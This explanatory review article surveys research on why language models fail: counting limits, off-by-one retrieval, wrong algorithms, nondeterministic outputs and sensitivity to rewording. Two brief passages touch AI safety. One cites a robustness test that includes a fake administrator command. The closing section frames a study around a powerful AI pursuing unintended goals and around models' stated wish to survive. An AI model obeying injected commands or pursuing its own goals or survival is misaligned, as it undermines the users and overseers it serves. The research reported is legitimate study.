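Reasoning did not help on average. In 77 models that Dai and Fan could test with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a chain of thought has no way to refer to individual items when the items are identical. A model can write "37 so far", but it cannot mark which "a" was the 37th. Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting limit was 89, could follow about 300 links between named words, where each step has a label it can find again. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the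 number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In another case, a model abandoned its tally at 93 and settled on 198, which happened to be correct.

The first version of the paper, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), made stronger claims. It used a different test on just over 100 model variants, and 500 was the most common wrong guess past the limit. It concluded that models count by working through a finite set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, rather than by following a counting rule, and that reasoning and coding draw on the same set.

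The latest version is more careful. It treats counting as a possible test of a wider ability to keep a running summary of a task, and it presents the link to long practical tasks as a hypothesis. Only two cases remain as evidence that counting draws on a stock shared with other tasks. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity, and applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, though the second effect was hard to separate from that of a longer prompt.

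### Is the count lost or overruled?

The first version also reported that the count can no longer be read from inside the network at the point where the model fails. This appears to contradict Ait Hou and colleagues, who could usually read the true count even when the model's answer was wrong.

The latest version narrows the disagreement. Dai and Fan fitted probes to six open-weight models on sequences within the models' capacity, then applied them to longer ones. In the early layers, the estimate still rose with the true count, but at 30% to 50% of the within-capacity rate in five models and 6% in the sixth. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. No layer gave the exact count past the limit, so only a rough estimate of size remained.

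The two studies may describe different failures. On a short list, the network appears to form the right count, and late layers then replace it with a number they are biased towards. On a very long sequence, the internal states for neighbouring counts may become too similar to tell apart, so the network has no exact count to output. One of Dai and Fan's experiments supports this reading. They scattered the target letter among other items and kept its count well below each model's limit. The six models gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, but in three of them a probe recovered the exact count more often than the model gave it, much as with the short lists.

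Part of the contrast could come from the probes. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to lists of up to ten words and applied it to longer lists, its estimates never went much above ten and were always wrong. Dai and Fan also used probes beyond the range they had fitted, which could make the count look more degraded than it is. But they have separate evidence from altering the network. In three of the six models, shifting the count signal at every item changed the answer when the sequence was within capacity but had little effect when it was longer, so in those models, at least, something other than the probe changes at the limit.

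Gemma 2 27B, which appears in both studies, counted up to 21 identical letters but got none of the lists of 13, 14 or 15 common words right. The prompts differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a capacity measured on one kind of list applies to another.

### Returning the sentence next door

A model can also be off by one when it has to find a passage in a document. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) gave models a transcript of a US House of Representatives session with 2,772 sentences (about 120,000 tokens), each marked with its start and end times in milliseconds. The models received a quotation of one to ten sentences and had to return its start and end times. McCammon counts an error as off by one if the start or the end is wrong by exactly one sentence.

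In one example, the passage began at 7,544,330 milliseconds, but the model answered 7,558,890, the start of the next sentence. The clip would have lost its opening sentence but played smoothly, so a listener would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The share of such errors depended heavily on how McCammon laid out the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, found the exact times in 91.1% of trials when the quotation came before the transcript and each sentence came before its times. Accepting answers that were one sentence off would have raised this to 96.1%. With both orders reversed, it was exact in only 38.9% of trials, but exact or one sentence off in 75.6%, so it often found the right part of the transcript but missed the boundary. A plausible reason is that when the times come first, the numbers right after a sentence belong to the next one.

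Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in the poor layout from 37% to between 71% and 77%, and used about 600 to 750 extra tokens. Across the six Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models in the main test, small models tended to miss the passage entirely, larger ones were more often off by one sentence, and the largest were mostly exact. Off-by-one errors can therefore be an intermediate stage between failing at a task and doing it reliably. The figures for each layout come from 60 passages in one transcript, each tried three times, and all of these models are at least a year old.

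### Fetching a neighbour's value

Many tasks require a model to link a name to a value, such as a customer to a balance or a variable in a program to its current contents. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it in nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose a prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then asks what Tim loves. They found that models combine three ways of reaching the answer:

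- A positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth clause and takes the item found there.
- A lexical mechanism looks up whatever goes with the word "Tim".
- A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer directly to the word "tea".

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers also gave the model "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asked about Ann. They then copied the model's internal state from just before its answer into the run on the first prompt. That state contained three clues: the second clause, the name "Ann" and the word "pie". In the first prompt these lead to jam, ale and pie respectively, so the model's answer showed which mechanism had determined it.

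With 20 clauses, position decided nearly every answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it decided only about 20%. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three clues but came from clauses close to the position in the copied state. The positional signal seems to blur there, so that it covers several neighbouring entries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of entry i as

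score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = L) + w_ref · 1(i = R)

P, L and R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and the w's are their weights. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ grows towards the middle of the list. The other two terms each apply to a single entry, because 1(…) equals 1 for that entry and 0 for the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, this formula matched the model's actual probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44.

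This explains why a wrong value would tend to be a neighbour's, but not how often it happens. The researchers deliberately made the signals conflict, whereas in an ordinary prompt the two sharp signals correct the blurred one. Errors should become more likely where the sharp signals weaken. The lexical signal weakened when the researchers put long stretches of filler between the entries, for a total of 10,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues (2024), quoted by McCammon, had already observed the error itself. When they asked the model Yi-34B for one value among many similar pairs, it often returned a value located near the target.

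### Counting with code

A language model does not need to count unaided when it can write a program that reads the data directly, for instance from a file, because the program will count perfectly. The two main counting studies did not let the models run code, so their scores do not apply to agents that do.

Using a program to count doesn't help if the model miscopies the data into it. Dai and Fan told two models to copy a row of letters into a tool, with no counting involved. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to 420 letters, then began to leave out whole blocks, so its copies were 50 to 200 letters short. Claude Sonnet 5 copied exactly up to 448 letters, then began to repeat material. A program would have counted these faulty copies correctly and returned a wrong total without warning. The remedy is to give the program a reference to the stored data instead of a copy typed by the model.

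A model also doesn't use code when it does not treat a step as counting. Ait Hou and colleagues reworded their question so that the model had to say how many arguments it would pass to a tool, and Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B still had trouble with odd numbers. In a memory test by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues (2024), which McCammon also cites, a model had to add a quotation to a particular later reply, such as the fifth after the request. The most common failure was miscounting the replies, usually by one. Few people would think to write a program for that, and neither counting study measured how often a model that could run code would choose to.

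Finding a passage in a transcript is similar. For word-for-word quotations, McCammon recommends ordinary text search instead of a language model because it is cheaper, faster and more accurate. When the wording differs slightly, a search program can first cut the transcript down to a short extract, from which the model picks the sentences. In McCammon's main test, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points, with the largest gains for the weakest models.

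## Choosing the wrong method and carrying it out correctly

A program carries out its steps without slips even when the method is wrong. A wrong method is hard to spot because each step follows from the one before, and the fault lies in the choice of algorithm or operation, or in the reading of the question. In a word problem, for example, a model may convert units unnecessarily or use an irrelevant number.

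Suppose a model has to pay an exact amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. The obvious method is to keep taking the largest coin that fits in the amount left. Programmers call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. To pay 6, it uses three coins, a 4 and two 1s, but two 3s would be enough.

| Target | Greedy rule | Fewest coins |
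|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 + 1 | 4 + 1 |
| 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| 9 | 4 + 4 + 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 |
| 10 | 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 4 + 3 + 3 |

The rule fails only when the target is 2 more than a multiple of 4, starting from 6. That is 24 of the targets from 1 to 100, so it is right for the other 76. With US coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents it never fails, which makes it look safer than it is. A method that works for any set of coins finds the best result for every smaller amount first:

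fewest(n) = 1 + min(fewest(n − 1), fewest(n − 3), fewest(n − 4))

For 6, the first coin leaves 5, 3 or 2. Making 5 or 2 takes two more coins and making 3 takes one, so the best choice is to leave 3, for a total of two coins.

A reader who checks the greedy answer by adding 4 + 1 + 1 gets 6 and finds nothing wrong. A few tests may not reveal the error either. A greedy program tested on three different targets picked at random from 1 to 100 passes all three about 43% of the time.

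### Wrong ideas and faulty code

In competitive programming, a contestant has to find an algorithm and then write a program that passes hidden tests within a time limit. A contestant can get either part right and the other wrong. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had medallists from international contests review line by line 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from people with similar contest ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. Only the people made errors in setting up variables or formatting input and output.

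Part of this contrast arises because the comparison is with contestants who had the same rating as o3-mini. If o3-mini writes cleaner code than they do, it has to be weaker at something else, or its rating would be higher. The result means that ideas were its weak point relative to its overall level. It doesn't mean that its ideas were worse than those of people in general, since its rating was in the top 5% of contestants. The model was also at a disadvantage because it could not run its code. Its programs failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem 45 more times than people's did, and a contestant can catch that kind of mistake before submitting.

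The models in the study did best on problems they could solve by combining well-known techniques. Most did much worse when the solution depended on noticing something particular about the problem, as in game theory or in tasks where the contestant has to find the greedy rule that works. All of them had trouble with problems that split into many special cases, often because they missed one.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separated the two parts by experiment. They gave 19 models 83 contest problems under three conditions: writing the program directly, writing a plan in words first, and receiving a correct plan written by the problem's setter or tester. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

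| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 51.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |

Putting the expert's plan in the prompt cut GPT-5's failures from 27 problems to 14, so roughly half of them came from not having the right method. Turning a correct plan into a working program was an even larger obstacle for the average model. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that o3-mini was good at implementation, because they compared it with people, who also write faulty code.

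Planning first did not help on average, and it made o3 worse. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a subtly wrong plan can lock a model into a flawed approach. In their study, an expert programmer examined 22 plans, 11 each from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and judged 15 correct. Twelve of the correct plans led to accepted programs, but none of the seven faulty ones did. Five of the faulty plans used the wrong algorithm, and two had the right idea but were too slow.

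Only one plan was based on a serious misreading of its problem, in which DeepSeek-R1 invented a constraint that ruled out valid solutions. The wrong algorithms were often closer to the right one. One problem required combining the longest path that ends at each point with the longest path that starts there, and GPT-5's plan tracked only the first. Another DeepSeek-R1 plan treated a restricted shift as free movement. The sample is small and only one expert judged it, but these are clear cases of plans that read well and solve a slightly different problem from the one given.

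In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems. When the models had to explain their approach before coding, 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115 were programs that ran in time but gave a wrong answer. Jha and Jha take this as evidence of poor algorithmic reasoning, but a coding mistake in a sound algorithm can also produce a wrong answer, so these counts don't show how often the models chose the wrong method. They also ran at most three tests per problem, so a program that was right for most inputs could have passed. And they capped the output at 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the scores probably understate what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

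Models have since become better at coding. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.52% in September 2026 on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard for an older and easier set of problems than LiveCodeBench Pro. Vals AI has stopped running new models on it because scores have levelled off near the top. The balance between wrong ideas and faulty code that researchers found in o3-mini and GPT-5 may not hold for these stronger models.

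### How far to trust a list of causes

Outside programming, there is usually no expert plan to substitute for the model's, so researchers classify errors by reading the model's chain of thought. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, on 1,000 grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5-turbo got 151 wrong. The study used GPT-4o-mini to look for the first mistake in each wrong solution, and it attributed 75 to faulty reasoning, 50 to calculation and 17 to misreading the question.

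Parupudi then grouped every sentence from all 1,000 solutions by similarity of meaning and calculated what share of each group came from solutions with a correct final answer. The share was 100% for sentences about the total cost of items and zero for sentences about combinations with restrictions, such as choosing pizza toppings. These shares may not reflect what the model could and could not do. The second group held only 11 sentences, which may have come from very few problems, and with well over a hundred groups, a few would have looked unusually good or bad by chance.

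Later models have improved on some combinatorial tasks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored perfectly on one family of these problems, on which GPT-5 had scored 53%. Models still had difficulty with the hardest families, which the study attributes to the problems' combinatorial structure rather than their size.

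The categories themselves can be unreliable. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure how often models notice a necessary part of a problem and then drop or misapply it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 1,546 wrong answers from 12 models to word problems in eleven languages. Half of these answers fitted more than one category, and the software assigned each answer to the first category that matched. The share assigned to the category Beesetty set out to measure ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the software tried the categories.

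Native speakers also reviewed 179 of the solutions. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The speakers and the grader agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (0.93), but barely more than expected by chance on whether the model had dropped part of the problem (0.09). Much of the disagreement came from differences in the instructions. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, about as high as the agreement between the two groups of people.

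Some of the supposed misreadings were caused by translation errors. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems were missing an essential clause. The models solved the problems as translated, but the grader marked their answers as reasoning failures because they differed from the official ones.

A stronger way to establish a cause is to change it and observe the effect. *TRUE* (2026) adds a suspected source of error to questions that a model answered correctly and removes it from questions that the model got wrong. On competition mathematics, calculating areas and applying formulas had the largest effects, so these failures were also concentrated in particular kinds of step.

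### A shortcut that covers almost every case

A model can learn a method that works on nearly everything it has seen but fails elsewhere. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch only on solutions. Its vocabulary had 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. Each training example listed the 16 squares of a starting board, followed by the tiles to move.

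A conventional algorithm, the teacher, produced solutions for a million random boards. Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 boards it had not seen. It solved 2,998, 2,996 of them with exactly the teacher's moves. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. The model made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

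The cause was the choice of training boards. Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would contain fewer than one on average. Every training example ended with nearly solved positions, but these always came after a long list of moves and were almost certainly never starting boards.

A test on more random boards would not have revealed the problem, because it would have left out the same cases as the training data. People would also be unlikely to test those cases, since a person who can solve a scrambled board can finish one that needs a single move. Chatbots learn from far more varied text than this model did, so we can't infer from the demonstration how often they have gaps of this kind.

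### Settling on a path too early

A model may also start with the wrong method even when it is capable of finding the right one. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for signs of this in the probabilities that models assign to each token of a chain of thought. A model is confident about the next token when one candidate has nearly all the probability, and less confident when several have similar probabilities. The researchers measured this confidence over the first 128 tokens of each chain, over longer stretches up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole chain, and used each measurement to try to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

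They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for picking out more of the wrong answers with fewer false alarms. The quantity of interest is

Δ(T) = score from the first T tokens − score from the whole chain

If Δ(T) is positive for some T, the rest of the chain makes failure harder to predict. Thoria and colleagues interpret this as committed failure, in which the model settles on a wrong path early. If the whole chain always predicts best, they call this persistent uncertainty. Of 23 combinations of a model and a test, 14 showed the first pattern and 9 the second. The same model could show different patterns on different tests, as GPT-4o did on science questions and mathematics.

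The evidence for the distinction is suggestive but not strong. The average gain from using only the early tokens was 0.013, and the gains in most of the 14 combinations, taken individually, could have been due to chance. The method also identifies only when a failure becomes predictable, which does not establish that the model has chosen a wrong algorithm.

Thoria and colleagues argue that committed failures recur from run to run, so taking the most common answer would not catch them. Their own test suggests that these failures recur less consistently than that. They asked three models each question 15 times, and disagreement between runs was a much better sign of a wrong answer (scoring about 0.78) than uncertainty within one run (about 0.42). This held even for Gemma 4 31B, which they had classed as committed on that test. Perhaps a model that settles early in every run does not always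 settle on the same path.

Changing the start of the chain gives more direct evidence. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mix of solutions that went straight to the answer and solutions that stopped and backtracked. Forcing the chain to open with "Okay", "Let" or "To" could switch a model from one style to the other, with large changes in length and accuracy. A style of reasoning is not an algorithm, but the result shows that a single early token can strongly affect the rest of the solution.

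### Failing with the right method in hand

Models can fail even when they are given the method. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain number of disks. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same size, both here and on a puzzle with jumping checkers.

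The paper drew wide criticism. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people had to cross a river under certain restrictions, and six or more pairs can't do this in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs need only 11 crossings.

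Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their lists of moves short to save space, and some had written that they were doing so. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and accuracy collapsed at about seven or eight. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

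Lawsen's most useful experiment was to ask models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few for firm statistics. So the models could state the algorithm correctly but could not follow it by hand through a long series of moves. An agent that runs code can leave those moves to the computer, provided it writes the right algorithm.

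## Same question, different answer: repeated runs and small changes of wording

A model may give different answers when the same question is repeated exactly or slightly reworded. Researchers study the first effect by running an identical input several times. They study the second with variants of the question, which test the same ability with different wording, names, numbers or layout. A single run of each version can't separate the two effects.

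### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Sampling is one source of variation. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, but identical prompts often still get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

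The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model adds a very large number of terms for every token. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

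Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation between repeated runs to how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so the changes look random to them. A common explanation had been that graphics chips do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

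The lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

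*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, like batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought.

Deterministic software makes errors easier to reproduce but does not make answers more accurate. If two answers are almost equally likely, the model will give the same one every time, and it may be the wrong one.

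### How much scores vary between runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by running every test 30 times. It compared 12 models using a plain prompt and, separately, ten strategies using one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure built around the model, such as asking for a chain of thought or searching through several partial solutions. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and writing sonnets.

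On one task, answering questions that require facts from several articles, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. So someone who ran the top two strategies once each would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher. Across all the tasks, the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, also varied least between runs, and the same was true of the highest-scoring strategy.

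Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation. Scores were about as spread out at temperature zero as at 0.7. Clearer prompts and better software for extracting the answers raised the average score but left the spread unchanged. More reasoning effort used more tokens without reliably improving quality or consistency. On an arithmetic puzzle, replacing the rough scoring of partial solutions with an exact check raised the average and narrowed the spread, so at least some of the variation came from errors in choosing which partial solutions to pursue.

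They also divided the variation in scores on individual questions by source. Differences between tasks, systems and questions explained most of it, differences between whole runs explained only about 1%, and roughly a quarter remained unexplained. The 1% means that one whole run is seldom much better than another, but individual answers can still change between runs. If a model gets question 5 right and question 9 wrong in one run, then does the opposite in the next, its total score stays the same. Changes of this kind would fall in the unexplained quarter.

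### Adding a clause that should not matter

Much of the research on variants starts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates for generating new versions. Its best-known test added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many pencils a class owns might include the detail that six are short, and a model might wrongly subtract six. Adding one such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

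Smaller drops on these tests are harder to interpret. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 questions will fall between about 84% and 96% in 95% of cases. A difference of three or four points between two sets may therefore be due to chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and a drop would then reflect that difficulty rather than sensitivity to how the question looks. Neither chance nor harder arithmetic can explain a drop as large as the one from the added clause.

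A study from August 2026 used the same 100 problems to test somewhat newer models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 4,473 variants in seven categories, at up to five levels of severity. These are the scores for some of the categories, in percent, with the more heavily altered questions counting for more:

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
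|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were barely affected by rewording, typing errors or irrelevant sentences. This suggests that the earlier weakness was not a fixed property of language models. It doesn't prove that the weakness has gone, because the inserted sentences differed from the clauses in *GSM-Symbolic*.

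All four models did worse when Golsefid added conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. Some of these failures are arguably not errors. A model that follows a user's instruction to ignore part of a problem is marked wrong, but the user may have wanted the answer it gave.

The clearest weakness was on problems with an impossible premise, such as a farmer giving away 30 of 20 eggs. The three larger models scored 7% or 8% on these, usually doing the arithmetic and returning a number. Phi-4-mini, the smallest and otherwise weakest model, scored 47%. The models usually noticed when essential information was missing, scoring 92% to 95%. The instructions asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have made the models less likely to object to impossible premises, although they still usually objected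 when information was missing. All four models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

### Typing errors, spacing and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested larger models on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They applied 15 kinds of change intended to preserve the meaning, and grouped them by the part of the prompt they affected. Word-level changes included typing errors and split words. Padding put extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context included invented personas and emotional phrases. The table gives each model's original accuracy and the average change in percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples:

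| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −3.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −5.5 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | −3.4 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | −2.0 | −6.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Different changes hurt different models. Padding had almost no effect on the two commercial models but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by more than six points. Paraphrasing hurt GPT-5 and slightly helped the open-weight models, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in more standard language. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Combining two changes could do far more damage, with drops of up to about 45% for Qwen3-8B on one test.

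The table probably understates what both commercial models can do, because they had to answer with only a letter and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write a chain of thought, its accuracy improved more than its robustness. The average loss from the three most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### A flip is not a fall in accuracy

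An average can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Someone rewords all of them, and ten right answers become wrong while ten wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 20 results have flipped. In general,

change in accuracy = share that flips from wrong to right − share that flips from right to wrong

A user who relied on one of the ten answers that became wrong would not be helped by the steady average.

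In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) measured how often three small open-weight models, released in 2023 and 2024, "flipped", meaning that they got a problem right but a reworded variant wrong. They paired 677 problems from GSM8K with variants that either changed the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars", and ran the models at a temperature of zero. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1% of the pairs, Llama 3 8B on 33.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 28.8%. New names caused flips on 18% to 27% of the pairs, and new number formats on 40% to 63%.

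These rates are high for such slight changes, but they do not measure how far accuracy fell, because they leave out answers that went from wrong to right. They also come from models with at most eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

To find where the flips arose inside the networks, Han and colleagues took 60 flips in each model and copied parts of the internal state from the run on the original question into the run on the variant. This could restore the right answer in 43 cases for Llama 3, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. The Llama 3 result suggests that the disturbance in that model passed through a few identifiable layers. The researchers also tried to repair the flips, but even in Llama 3 their best method corrected only 12% of them.

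Romanou and colleagues capture flips in both directions. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Between-question variance measures how much questions differ in difficulty, after averaging over the variants of each one. Within-question variance measures how much the result changes between variants of the same question. Two models could both score 80% on every version of a test but differ in where their variance lies. If one always fails the same fifth of the questions, all its variance is between questions. If the other fails each question in a fifth of its variants, all its variance is within questions, and only this model is sensitive to wording.

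By this measure, changes in the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The calculation assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. That is reasonable for the open-weight models, because the researchers read their probabilities directly. But the researchers queried the commercial models through the developers' servers, where answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. Running each variant several times would separate the two.

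### Bias and variance in repeated runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent from run to run. They did the work in a research programme at Anthropic, and their question comes from AI safety. A powerful system might fail by steadily pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, or it might fail in erratic ways that serve no goal, like a person who is "a hot mess". They split the error on each question into two parts:

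error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers from separate runs scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Take a question with two options, and write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). If the model is wrong in a share p of its runs, its average answer is (1 − p, p). Adding up the squared distances gives

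bias² = p² + p² = 2p²

variance = (1 − p) · 2p² + p · 2(1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The error is the sum of these, 2p, so variance's share of it is 1 − p.

| Share of runs wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

When the model improves from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, both bias and variance fall. Bias falls faster, so variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 90%. A high variance share therefore does not mean that a model is unreliable. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about larger models. Total error usually falls as models grow, but the share due to variance may rise or fall.

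For a whole test, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Unlike accuracy, this ratio distinguishes random from systematic error. If two models are both 90% accurate on two-option questions, the ratio is 90% for a model that is equally likely to err on every question and zero for one that always misses the same questions.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they wanted to survive. Each question was usually run at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from run to run,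 so the variance on those tests includes some sensitivity to the prompt. The main results use a formula based on log probabilities, but one based on squared distances gave similar patterns.

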